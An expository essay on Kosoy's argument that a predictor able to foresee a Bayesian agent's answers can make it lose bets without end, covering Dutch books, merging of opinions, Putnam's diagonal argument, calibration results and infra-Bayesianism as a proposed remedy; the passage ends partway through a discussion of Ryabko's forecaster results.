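# Bayesian and quasi-Bayesian agents facing a predictor they cannot simulate

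## Bayesian agents, Dutch books and environments too complex to simulate

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker that assigns probabilities to possible states of the world, revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have long used it as their standard model of rational choice under uncertainty. In March 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), argued that this model is flawed because a predictor who knows more than the agent and can foresee its choices can keep offering it bets that it willingly takes and loses, without end.

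Kosoy traces the problem to the hypotheses a Bayesian agent can hold. The agent has to compute with them, so each must be fairly simple, and an agent with only simple hypotheses is in effect certain that the world is simple. That certainty is misplaced if the world contains a predictor more powerful than the agent. In her remedy, which she first called quasi-Bayesianism and is now called infra-Bayesianism, a single hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst case over that set.

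### What a Bayesian agent does

Call the Bayesian agent Bob. He alternates between acting and observing, and the record of his actions and observations is a *history*. A *hypothesis* is a full description of how the environment might behave, giving the probability of each possible next observation after every history. Bob's *hypothesis class* contains all the hypotheses he takes seriously, and his *prior* assigns each of them a positive starting weight, with the weights summing to 1. After each observation, he updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that observation and then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. A hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero, whatever Bob observes.

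A *policy* is a rule that fixes what Bob does after every history. A deterministic policy names one action each time, while a randomised policy sets the odds with which he picks among several. The *expected utility* of a policy π is its average payoff, where the average runs over the hypotheses with the prior's weights:

U(π) = w₁U₁(π) + w₂U₂(π) + …

Here wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis i, and Uᵢ(π) is what policy π earns on average if hypothesis i is true. Bob follows a policy that maximizes U.

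Take a bet on a yes-no question that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one, with nothing won or lost by refusing. If Bob thinks "yes" 60% likely, answering yes is worth 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 1 = $0.26 to him, and answering no is worth 0.4 × 1.10 − 0.6 × 1 = −$0.16. Tossing a fair coin to decide is worth $0.05, halfway between the two. Randomising gains him nothing here, and the point is general. Suppose a policy π follows π₁ with probability p and π₂ with probability 1 − p. Then

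U(π) = p·U(π₁) + (1 − p)·U(π₂) ≤ the larger of U(π₁) and U(π₂),

because an average cannot exceed the largest thing in it. Any randomised policy amounts to rolling all the dice in advance and then following whichever deterministic policy they pick out, so some deterministic policy is always among the best. (This assumes that the environment responds to what Bob does and not to the odds he set himself.) Randomising can tie with the best, of course. If Bob thinks "yes" exactly 50% likely, then yes, no and any mixture of the two are all worth five cents. A Bayesian is free to toss a coin in such a case, but expected utility gives him no reason to.

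### The classical Dutch book

A well-known argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability also involves betting. It uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together cost one side money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey, who remarked more or less in passing in 1926 that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke those laws.

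Suppose Carol is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it will not. Her credences (degrees of belief) sum to 1.2, but the laws of probability require them to sum to 1. She considers $0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bookie sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If her credences had been 40% and 40%, the bookie would have bought the two tickets from her for $0.80 and collected $1.

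The *Dutch book theorem* generalises the example. If an agent's credences break the axioms of probability, there is a set of bets at the agent's own odds on which the agent loses whatever happens. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the *converse theorem*, that no such set of bets exists if the credences obey the axioms. If every bet in a finite set is fair under the same probability distribution, the expected total winnings under that distribution are zero, so the total cannot be negative in every possible case. This argument covers only finite sets of bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses books against agents who satisfy the basic axioms but violate stronger norms, such as the addition rule for infinitely many alternatives.

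Carol's bookie can work out which tickets to sell her from her credences alone, without a weather forecast. This is why philosophers treat her loss as a sign that something is wrong within her system of beliefs and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this kind of loss from losing to a bookmaker who has a better forecast, which happens to sensible people.

Bob's credences obey the axioms, so nobody can exploit him the way the bookie exploited Carol. Kosoy's predictor wins because it forecasts both the world and Bob better than Bob does. Kosoy calls this a "Dutch book", which stretches the term slightly. The interesting part of the argument is the claim that Bob keeps losing, rather than losing once or twice to a better-informed opponent. One would expect a good Bayesian to notice the pattern and adjust, and there is a theorem about when he does.

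### When the truth is among the hypotheses

A setting is *realizable* if the agent's hypothesis class contains the true environment and the prior gives it positive weight, however small. Such a prior has what the field calls a "grain of truth". Bayesian learning works very well in realizable settings. Suppose Bob forecasts with the weighted mixture of all his hypotheses, and the true one has prior weight w. The mixture then gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. If w = 1/1000, the probability Bob assigned to everything he has seen is always at least a thousandth of the probability assigned by someone who knew the truth from the start. The shortfalls from bad forecasts multiply together and would soon exceed that factor of a thousand, so he can make only a limited number of them.

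David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the full result, the theorem on *merging of opinions*, in 1962. With probability 1, the gap between Bob's forecasts and the true probabilities shrinks to zero for all future events at once, however remote. Kosoy (2017) points out in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that the time this takes depends on the prior weight of the truth, but that once Bob has learned the truth, even his arbitrarily long-range forecasts are reliable.

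Brittany Gelb (2025) points out in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that the theorem covers only what Bob will observe if he keeps following his current policy, not what he would have observed under another. If he always pulls the left lever, he will end up with excellent forecasts about it, but he may hold a false opinion about the right lever forever.

Outside the realizable setting the guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome depends on the case. Gelb illustrates this with an agent who watches an endless series of coin flips and assumes that they are independent, with some fixed but unknown bias, all biases being equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the agent puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (h + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that goes back to Laplace. If the coin does have a fixed bias, the estimate converges to it. (For the next flip, this follows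 from the law of large numbers. The merging theorem does not strictly apply, because no single bias has positive weight when there is a continuum of them.) If the flips instead alternate between heads and tails, no hypothesis in the class fits, and the estimate converges to 1/2. That estimate misses the pattern entirely, but it is the best the class can offer and may be acceptable.

Her last sequence is harder on the agent, whose forecasts never become accurate even though it updates correctly throughout. The sequence starts with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails, and each run is twice as long as the one before. After 31 flips the agent has seen 21 heads and gives heads a probability of 22/33, or two thirds, on the next flip. The next 32 flips are all tails, which lowers the estimate to about one third, and the 64 flips after that are all heads.

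That sequence is easy to compute, and the agent's designer could add it to the hypothesis class. Kosoy worries about environments that can't be added, because a hypothesis that described them exactly would take more computation than the agent has. She thinks this is the normal situation for anything that acts in the real world. Theorems about misspecified priors (priors that give the truth no weight) do exist, but in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) she said that they assume an ergodic environment, which is roughly one that settles in the long run into a fixed pattern of probabilities, as a gas does when it reaches thermal equilibrium. She objected that everything interesting happens before equilibrium.

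### Omega, and uncertainty without probabilities

The predictor in Kosoy's argument is called Omega, a name often used for predictors in decision theory. Omega is best known from Newcomb's problem, in which a player takes either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. Before the player chooses, Omega puts $1 million in the closed box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The prediction is always right, so players who take one box get $1 million and those who take both get $1,000, even though taking the second box seems to add $1,000 at the moment of choice.

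In the betting argument, Omega only decides which questions to offer bets on. It knows more than Bob about the true answers, and it can work out in advance what Bob will say. The second ability is why Bob's hypotheses cannot include Omega. Kosoy told Filan that she sees predictors as a special case of the wider problem, since an agent cannot have an exact model of something running an exact model of the agent.

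Her remedy draws on *Knightian uncertainty*, a term from economics for uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities. For example, someone who knows that the second of two binary digits is the opposite of the first, but has no opinion about the first, has Knightian uncertainty about whether the pair is 01 or 10. A strict Bayesian never has this kind of uncertainty, because the prior assigns a probability to every possibility.

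### Where the argument comes from

Kosoy reached the problem in 2016 through AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior covers every computable environment. AIXI itself is not computable, so when two such agents meet, neither has the other among its hypotheses. Capping the computation each hypothesis may use does not help, because the agent handling all of them still uses more than the cap. She proposed letting agents hold *incomplete models*, which constrain the environment without settling the probability of everything in it.

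Kosoy's 2017 paper works this out for pure forecasting, where the agent only observes. In one example, every second digit in a binary stream repeats the one before. Even if the sequence of first digits is too complex for the forecaster to compute, it can still learn that the second digit of each pair copies the first. Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecasting method whose predictions converge to every model on the list that is true of the environment. This result is a counterpart to merging of opinions, with a somewhat weaker notion of convergence.

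The betting version appeared on 23 March 2020, in a short comment on the web forum LessWrong. Kosoy had already been arguing for "quasi-Bayesianism" for some time, and many of her readers more or less took Bayesianism for granted. The comment used the Bayesians' own favourite kind of argument against them. That August, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Kosoy and her collaborator Alex Appel (signing as Vanessa and Diffractor), dropped the name "quasi-Bayesianism" and replaced the earlier posts on incomplete models with a more general theory. It added the prefix "infra" to its versions of the usual notions, so that an infradistribution takes the place of a probability distribution. The theory's basic ingredient, sets of probability distributions, had already been studied as imprecise probability and used in mathematical economics. Kosoy told Filan that the main novelty was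 connecting these sets with reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn by acting and collecting rewards.

These researchers study this problem because they want to prove results about how an AI system will behave, and any such system has to act in a world more complex than itself.

The 2020 posts are difficult, and their introduction now has a note directing newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a sequence whose first post, from May 2025, presents the betting argument. Gelb renames Kosoy's victim from Alice to Bob, adds a quasi-Bayesian counterpart named Ingrid, and gives numbers for the bets, which Kosoy had left unspecified. Omega chooses one of two yes-no questions to ask, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. The agent can decline to bet, or it can answer and win $1.10 if right or lose $1 if wrong.

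## How the predictor wins bets against a Bayesian

Bob never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always among his best, so Kosoy assumes he follows one. He also never turns down an even-odds bet if he may choose which side to take, because the two sides have exactly opposite values to him and at least one must be worth zero or more. Kosoy's argument also relies on Omega knowing the answers and being able to foresee what Bob will say.

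Omega can therefore work out Bob's answer to each of its questions and offer him bets only on the ones he would get wrong. Each bet looks acceptable to Bob, so he takes it, and he loses every time. Omega does not rig the answers or lie about the odds. Kosoy adds that Bob may know, in some sense, that Omega is cheating him, and still have no Bayesian grounds for refusing the bets.

To keep winning, Omega needs Bob to be wrong about something and to be predictable. Bob would not be predictable if he chose his answers by tossing a coin that Omega could not foresee. Whether he always bets depends on the odds. Real bookmakers take a cut. If a right answer paid only $0.90 and a wrong one cost $1, Bob would expect to lose on either side whenever he thought "yes" was between about 47% and 53% likely, so he could decline to bet. Even at even odds, he could decline if he thought "yes" was exactly 50%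 likely, since he would expect to gain nothing from either side. Gelb's version pays him ten cents more than even odds, so he always expects to gain by betting on at least one side.

### The two-question game

Call the two questions in Gelb's game A and B. Their answers are independent of each other, and each is as likely to be yes as no. Bob's policy fixes what he will say if Omega asks A and what he will say if Omega asks B. Suppose that he would say yes to either. There are four equally likely cases:

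| True answer to A | True answer to B | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either one | wins $1.10 |
| yes | no | B | loses $1 |
| no | yes | A | loses $1 |
| no | no | either one | loses $1 |

Bob wins only if he would have been right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time. His true expectation is

0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 per round.

A different policy would not help Bob. Whatever pair of answers he chooses, both are right in exactly one of the four cases. If Omega picked its question by tossing a coin, Bob would be right half the time and make five cents a round, so Omega's freedom to choose costs him 52.5 cents a round.

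Omega can predict Bob's answers without paradox because it does not tell him its prediction. Kosoy pointed out to Filan that nobody can tell an agent what it is going to do, because it might listen to the prediction and then do the opposite. Bob receives only question A or question B, and Omega works out his answer to each before choosing which one to ask.

Omega does not have to be very reliable either. If it uses its foresight in only one round out of ten and picks the question at random in the other nine, Bob still loses an average of a quarter of a cent per round (0.9 × $0.05 − 0.1 × $0.475 = −$0.0025).

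Bob would do better if he knew more, but giving Omega more questions to choose from would offset this. An agent who gets 70% of such questions right gets both right 49% of the time and makes about three cents a round on average. If Omega has a third question to choose from, the same agent loses an average of 28 cents a round. In general, an agent who is right with probability a on each of k independent questions can expect to make 2.1aᵏ − 1 dollars per round. Unless the agent is never wrong, this approaches a loss of one dollar as k grows. Kosoy's version, in which Bob loses every bet, is this limiting case.

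### Why the bet always looks good

When Omega asks him a question, Bob has some probability p that the true answer is yes. This is his final opinion, after he has taken account of everything he knows, including the fact that Omega chose to ask this question. The two bets are worth

- "yes": 1.10p − (1 − p) = 2.1p − 1
- "no": 1.10(1 − p) − p = 1.1 − 2.1p

and these always sum to 0.10. Two numbers that sum to 0.10 cannot both be below 0.05. So whatever p is, Bob sees a bet worth at least five cents. Refusing is worth nothing, and he bets.

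Both lines use the same p. This is the *causality assumption*: Bob's bet has no influence on the true answer or on which question Omega asked, so his opinion of the question stays the same whichever side he is considering. (He could drop the assumption, which raises problems of its own.)

An experienced gambler would be suspicious of this bet, because someone who offers better than even odds on a question of their own choosing probably knows something. The offer is therefore evidence that Bob can take into account, but doing so can only change p.

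Suppose Bob was going to say yes to either question, but realises that Omega will have looked for one where yes is wrong. In the table above, the true answer to Omega's question is yes in only one case out of four, so he lowers p to 0.25. The "yes" bet now looks worth −$0.475, which is what it was really worth. But the "no" bet now looks worth 1.1 − 2.1 × 0.25 = $0.575, so he says no. Omega predicted this reasoning and asked a question whose answer is yes, if it had one. If Bob foresees that too, he raises p to 0.75 and switches back to yes, which now looks worth $0.575. However many times he repeats this reasoning, he has to end up with some answer, and Omega chose its question based on its prediction of that answer. If he settles on p = 0.5, both bets look worth five cents, so he still bets.

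His suspicion has made the bet look better, since he expected to gain five cents when he had no idea of the answer and expects more than ten times as much once he distrusts Omega. If a single probability p has to cover both answers, distrusting one amounts to trusting the other, so no value of p can represent the belief that whichever answer he gives will be wrong.

The same kind of calculation appears in the philosophical literature on Newcomb's problem. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a buyer who follows *causal decision theory*, which says an agent should consider only what its choice causes, not what the choice is evidence of. A seller offers him two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. He knows the rules and that her predictions are right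 75% of the time.

The seller cannot have predicted that the buyer would buy both boxes, so at least one of them has money in it. His probabilities for "box 1 is full" and "box 2 is full" therefore sum to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/2. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 by buying that box, whatever he believes about her prediction. But the box he buys is full only a quarter of the time, so he loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25 on average. Once he has paid, he knows which box he chose, so he agrees with the seller that it is 75% likely to be empty.

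This seller doesn't need to know more about the outside world than the buyer does, because she fills the boxes herself. Gelb's Omega has to find questions that already have suitable answers, so it needs to know both Bob and those answers.

### Whether this is a Dutch book

The two-question game is not strictly a Dutch book, although *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls it one and describes Bob's net loss as guaranteed or "sure". Bob wins $1.10 whenever he would have been right about both questions, and about once in a million tries he would win ten rounds in a row. The converse theorem also rules out a strict Dutch book, because his credences obey the axioms.

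Bob's loss was not guaranteed, even though Omega picked the question because Bob would get it wrong. To call the loss certain is to treat the true answers as fixed, when they are what Bob was betting on. Michael Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, gives the example of someone who accepts a bet on heads when the coin, unknown to them, has already landed tails. The bet will lose, but the loss is not guaranteed, because the coin might have landed heads. Some well-known Dutch books also work only if the bookie never misjudges what the agent believes, and Rescorla argues that cases where the bookie does misjudge it have to count too. By that standard, cases in which Omega misreads Bob also have to count.

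The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a looser definition, proposed by Richard Pettigrew, under which the loss need only occur in every world that is possible as far as the agent can tell. This does not settle the matter either. Bob's hypotheses do not include Omega, so he may not regard the world in which he is losing money as possible. A test limited to the worlds he regards as possible is a poor way to detect a fault in his list of possibilities.

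A claim about the long run still holds. If Omega keeps playing, with a new, independent pair of questions each round, Bob has about an 8% chance of being ahead after ten rounds and less than a one-in-a-million chance after a hundred. After a thousand rounds, he should expect to be down about $475, with a standard deviation of only $29. By the law of large numbers, his average result converges with probability 1 to a loss of 47.5 cents a round, so his total losses grow without limit. But for any given number of rounds, there is still a possible world in which Bob is right about everything and Omega pays him $1.10 each time.

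Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding a step. On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale of the boxes for $0.20. The buyer expects that on Tuesday he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. This leaves him with a certain loss of $0.20, which he could have avoided by declining both offers. The trick works because the buyer can foresee on Monday that he will lose money on average on Tuesday. Kosoy's Bob may not foresee this, since he has no accurate hypothesis about Omega, so the trick does not directly apply to him.

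### The bookie with inside knowledge

Even if Bob is certain to lose in practice, that might not be evidence that he is irrational. Someone who bets on a horse against a stable hand who knows it is lame will probably lose, but we wouldn't conclude that they reason badly. On this view, a Dutch book reveals a fault in the agent only if the bookie is no better informed than the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hitchcock similarly argues that what the bookie has to know affects whether a Dutch book is evidence of irrationality. Carol's bookie passes this test because he needed only her credences, but Omega fails it on two counts, because it knows both the answers and what Bob will say.

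Oesterheld and Conitzer anticipate this objection. They suggest that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and give them to the seller, who never looks inside and so knows as much about the contents as the buyer. The same arrangement works with questions. Omega writes its chosen question on a card, seals it in an envelope and leaves. A bookie who has never met Bob and doesn't know the answer opens the envelope in front of him and offers the usual bet. She still makes 47.5 cents a round on average.

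This is somewhat of a technicality, because the choice of card still depends on Omega's knowledge, but the argument has some merit. If Bob and the bookie both know how Omega chose the card, they have the same information, yet each expects to profit from the other, and they cannot both be right. When Bob says "yes", the bookie concludes that the answer is probably no, while Bob, under the causality assumption, draws no such conclusion from his own choice. They disagree about how to use the information, so Bob cannot complain that the bookie had more of it. This reply is weaker against Kosoy's Bob, who may be unable to represent what Omega did.

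Inside knowledge is also hard to tell apart from better reasoning when the opponent's advantage is computing power. Suppose every question is whether some very distant decimal digit of pi is even. Bob knows the definition of pi, so he isn't missing any fact about the world, but he can't calculate the digit in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who fails to recognise a complicated logical truth. A bookie who knows it can make a book against this agent, who arguably has not been unreasonable. The entry adds that whether the agent's beliefs are inconsistent does not depend on what anybody knows. Omega's advantage is at least partly computational, since predicting Bob is also a calculation, so it is not obvious that the ignorant-bookie test was made for opponents like Omega.

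Kosoy's case looks stronger if we consider what Bob could have done rather than what Omega knows. Bob's ignorance explains why he gets the answers wrong, but he could have refused every bet and lost nothing. That policy is very easy to carry out and requires no knowledge of horses, digits of pi or Omega. After a thousand rounds, Bob is about $475 worse off than if he had followed it, and the gap keeps growing.

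Oesterheld and Conitzer explain why this comparison is fairer than most. One can make any decision theory look bad by inventing a problem that pays people for using a different one, so earning less proves little. They consider it much worse for an agent to lose money voluntarily when it could have walked away without losing anything. Also, nobody has an obvious reason to stage Newcomb's problem and hand out millions of dollars, but anyone with Omega's abilities could make a living by betting against Bob.

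Always refusing costs Bob five cents a round against a bookie who picks questions at random, so it is not the best policy everywhere. Bob also can't be blamed for losing his first few bets to the predictor, since sensible people sometimes lose money to a card sharp before they catch on. But it would count against him if he kept betting after hundreds of losses, when he could have refused at any time. The usual defence of Bayesian agents is that experience corrects their mistakes, and here that defence depends on whether losing can teach Bob to stop.

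## Why the Bayesian cannot learn the pattern

A Bayesian does learn from losing, provided that the pattern behind his losses is one of his hypotheses. For example, a crude Omega might assume that Bob will repeat his last answer, and pick its questions so that the true answer is always the opposite of that one. Bob remembers his last answer, so the hypothesis that the truth is always its opposite takes little computation to use. Each round doubles its weight relative to the hypothesis that the answers are fair coin flips. If the two start at 1% and 99%, the first is above 90% after ten rounds, and Bob wins every bet until the crude Omega changes its method.

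Kosoy's Omega chooses questions based on what Bob is about to say. Suppose it has enough questions to always find one where the answer Bob considers likelier is false, so he loses $1 every round. The causality assumption still holds, so his bet affects neither the question nor the answer. The true answer is then always the one Bob considers less likely. This pattern is easy to state, but Bob runs into trouble when he tries to use it as a hypothesis.

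### A hypothesis that contains the agent

To predict anything with this rule, Bob first has to compute his own forecast, which is the weighted average of what all his hypotheses predict. Computing that average takes more work than running any one hypothesis, so the rule takes more computation than any hypothesis he can hold. Gelb calls this limitation *irreflexivity* in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, meaning that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. On Filan's podcast, AXRP, Kosoy described the agent as "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Gelb expects the same difficulty for an AI system that models the hardware it runs on or rewrites its own code.

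A faster computer would not be enough for Bob to learn the pattern, because giving the rule weight in his forecast can make the rule's prediction wrong. Suppose he gives it a weight of 10%, and his other hypotheses together give "yes" a probability of 50%. If the rule predicts yes, his overall forecast for yes is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, so the truth is no and the rule is wrong. If the rule predicts no, his forecast for yes is 45%, so the truth is yes and the rule is wrong again.

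The rule can be right for a while if the other hypotheses are more one-sided. If they give yes a probability of 90%, Bob's forecast is at first above 80% whatever the rule predicts, so the rule can predict no and be right. But each success gives it more weight. Once it has more than about 44%, its own prediction is enough to move Bob's forecast across 50%, and from then on it fails.

### The diagonal argument

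Hilary Putnam used the same idea in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly any body of evidence supports any prediction. Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* explains that Putnam thought a good method of prediction should eventually learn any pattern that a computer could generate, and that a computer should be able to carry out the method.

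No method does both. For any computable forecaster, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by computing its forecast at each step and writing down a digit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. A computer can generate this sequence because it can run the forecaster, but the forecaster never gives the next digit a probability above 1/2. Mathematicians call this kind of construction a *diagonal argument*, after Georg Cantor's proof that any list of infinite sequences leaves some sequence out. Omega does much the same to Bob, except that it looks for questions with suitable answers instead of writing the answers itself.

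Statisticians met the problem in weather forecasting. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster is always certain of being calibrated in the long run. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) describes weather for which any such forecaster would be miscalibrated. If the forecast x is at most 1/2, it rains with probability x + 1/2, and otherwise with probability 1 − x. It then rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 30% of the days with a 70% forecast. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* gives a more extreme version, credited to Oakes and Dawid, in which it snows exactly when the forecaster gives snow a probability below 50%. Dawid concluded in 1985, in a passage Sterkenburg quotes, that "there is no universal algorithm"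 for induction.

Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that the shortest program for the sequence that reverses each of a forecaster's predictions is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the forecaster. The result carries over to computing time, because reversing a digit takes almost no computation once the forecast is known. So an agent slightly bigger than Bob could include Omega's pattern among its hypotheses and predict the answers, but there would be another pattern which that agent could not learn. For the same reason, Bob's designer can't fix him by adding the missing hypothesis, because that would only turn him into a different forecaster for Omega to predict.

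Putnam thought that scientists escape the argument because they wait for somebody to propose a theory and then accept the first one that fits the data. Sterkenburg replies that this method learns only the patterns that somebody proposes, just as a Bayesian learns only the patterns in his prior. Once a definite procedure generates the proposals, the same construction works against the method and that procedure combined.

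### Whether learning needs simulation

A commenter under Gelb's post doubted that a learner has to simulate its hypotheses. In the commenter's example, an unknown function assigns a number to every graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines). The two hypotheses are that the number is the size of the largest clique (a group of points all joined to one another) or of the largest independent set (a group with no two joined). Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either size for large graphs, so an efficient learner can't simulate either hypothesis. But if the learner may choose which graphs to ask about, it can find out which hypothesis is true with one query, about a graph of n points that are all joined. The largest clique there has n points and the largest independent set has one. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the whole hypothesis class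 rather than on how hard each hypothesis is to compute.

Kosoy accepted the example but thought it mostly immaterial. She replied that, outside contrived cases, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. She found it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class that is feasible to learn and also includes an exact description of the universe. People build learning algorithms because they don't know the facts in advance, so the class they start from has to be very broad.

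Her answer is about what one is likely to meet in practice, but there is a more direct answer for Bob. The clique learner ends up knowing which function is right but still can't predict the number for the next large graph. The commenter acknowledged that this might not be what Gelb meant by learning. Similarly, Bob could become convinced, in words, that the truth is always the opposite of what he expects, and still be unable to turn this into the forecast he needs to win bets.

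The commenter has a point about complexity, and Legg's paper supports it. If a sequence starts with a billion random digits and continues with zeros forever, a predictor that always predicts 0 will eventually be right every time, although no short program generates the sequence. A complex world can therefore be easy to predict where it matters. Omega's answers are hard for Bob in particular to predict because they depend on his forecasts.

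### Good forecasts and lost bets

Neither Kosoy nor Gelb works out what happens to Bob's beliefs as his losses mount. The calculation below does, using only a standard bound on mixtures of hypotheses.

Score each of Bob's forecasts by its *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability he gave to the true answer. The loss is zero if he was certain and right, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if he gave the truth 50%. It grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. For simplicity, suppose that his hypotheses disagree only about the answers and not about which questions Omega will ask. As in the realizable case, his mixture gives any sequence of answers at least w times the probability that a hypothesis of weight w gives it. Taking logarithms turns this into

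Bob's total log loss ≤ the hypothesis's total log loss + ln(1/w).

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves that this holds for every sequence, so it makes no difference whether any of the hypotheses is true.

Omega chooses questions so that Bob gave the true answer a probability of at most 1/2. His loss is then at least ln 2 per round, or t ln 2 after t rounds, and by the bound a hypothesis of weight w must have lost at least

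t ln 2 − ln(1/w).

A fair coin's log loss after t rounds is exactly t ln 2. As long as Omega keeps winning, a hypothesis to which Bob gave prior weight w therefore cannot get more than ln(1/w) ahead of the coin, however long the game lasts, so no hypothesis in his class captures the pattern. Suppose that a hypothesis with a weight of 1% had given the true answer a probability of 90% in each of the first eight rounds. Bob's mixture would then have given those eight answers a probability of at least 0.01 × 0.9⁸, or about 0.0043. A fair coin gives them (1/2)⁸, or about 0.0039, so Bob must have favoured the true answer in at least one round, and he would have won that bet.

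Now suppose that one of Bob's hypotheses, with weight w, is that the answers are fair coin flips. In round t he gives his preferred answer, the false one, a probability of 1/2 + dₜ, which leaves 1/2 − dₜ for the truth. His loss in that round is

−ln(1/2 − dₜ) = ln 2 − ln(1 − 2dₜ) ≥ ln 2 + 2dₜ,

because −ln(1 − x) is never less than x. His total can exceed the coin's by at most ln(1/w), so

2d₁ + 2d₂ + … + 2dₜ ≤ ln(1/w).

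The right-hand side doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so Bob's forecasts have to settle towards 50%. If w is 0.01, then ln(1/w) is about 4.6 and the dₜ sum to at most 2.3. Bob expects to gain 0.05 + 2.1d dollars from a bet on an answer to which he gives probability 1/2 + d. Over 1,000 rounds, the gains he expected when he placed the bets add up to at most 1,000 × 0.05 + 2.1 × 2.3, or about $55, but he loses $1,000.

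By the usual measure Bob has learned about as much as his class allows. His forecasts are almost as good as a fair coin's, and none of his hypotheses does much better. He is also badly miscalibrated, because whenever he puts "yes" above 50%, the answer is no. These facts are compatible because log loss hardly changes between a forecast of 50.2% and one of 49.8%, whereas his choice of bet depends entirely on which side of 50% he is. (This is also why a little noise that Omega could not foresee would make such a difference.)

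### Certain that the world is simple

Kosoy calls Bayesian agents dogmatic because they give probability one to the false claim that the world has low computational complexity. She told Filan on AXRP that Bayesians know about the problem but cannot avoid it within their framework.

Bob can be called dogmatic even though he takes the fair coin seriously. The coin hypothesis rules out no finite sequence of answers, so he never sees anything he considered impossible, but it is still a simple hypothesis on which the answers have nothing to do with his forecasts. By his own reckoning, the probability of losing his first 20 bets was at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. Most people would start to doubt their assumptions well before that, but Bob's reasoning has no such step. On the coin hypothesis, every other run of 20 answers was just as improbable. Updating only moves weight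 from one hypothesis to another, so his losses count against the coin only if another hypothesis in his class predicted them better.

Belot finds a similar certainty in all Bayesian forecasters. They give probability one to being well calibrated, but he proves that each of them fails even a weak test of calibration on typical sequences. ("Typical" has its topological sense here, in which a typical continuous curve has no slope anywhere.) Belot thinks this should worry people who believe that rationality requires coherent probabilities and updating by Bayes' rule. He doesn't think it need trouble a practising statistician, since calibration in this sense is remote from practical questions. For Bob the question is practical, because it costs him a dollar a round.

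People often defend Bob's assumption that the universe is simple by saying that it may be true. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal forecaster that mixes computable hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. It learns every computable pattern, and so, by Putnam's argument, it cannot be computable. One can approximate it, but Sterkenburg points out that a forecaster has to stop refining the approximation and issue a forecast. If the stopping rule is computable, the result is a computable forecaster, and the diagonal argument applies to it.

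Kosoy argues that this undermines the defence. A simple universe can't contain Solomonoff's uncomputable forecaster, so any agent in one must use a cut-down version. Justifying that version requires assuming that the universe takes little computation as well as being simple, which she considers false. Her point seems fair, since the universe would have to take less computation than the agent inside it.

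### When the truth is outside the class

An agent can be wrong in this way and still win most of its bets. The agent in Gelb's coin-flip example applies Laplace's rule to runs of doubling length, and its forecasts swing back and forth forever. After 63 flips it has seen 21 heads and 42 tails, and the next 64 flips are all heads. If it bets on every flip at Gelb's odds, it gets the first 21 wrong, has no preference on the next one, and gets the last 42 right. It comes out about $25 ahead on the run, and as the runs get longer it wins about two thirds of its bets. To beat it, a bookie would have to watch its forecasts and offer bets only in the first third or so of each run.

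The general theory is also more favorable to Bayesians than Kosoy's argument might suggest. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, looked for cases where mixing hypotheses fails because none of them is true. He found a set of forecasters for which every Bayesian mixture falls behind the best forecaster in the set by an amount proportional to time, although another method does not.

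Each of his experts has its own sequence of 0s and 1s, with a share p of 1s. As long as the data match its sequence, the expert gives a 1 probability p, and after the first mismatch it predicts the digit 2 forever. If p = 0.11, the expert with the right sequence has a log loss of about half a bit per digit, compared with one bit for a fair-coin guess. A forecaster who ignores the experts and always gives a 1 probability 11% does about as well as that expert. A Bayesian also has to find the right expert among a very large number of them, which adds at least another half bit per digit on average over the possible sequences, so the Bayesian does no better than a fair-coin guess.

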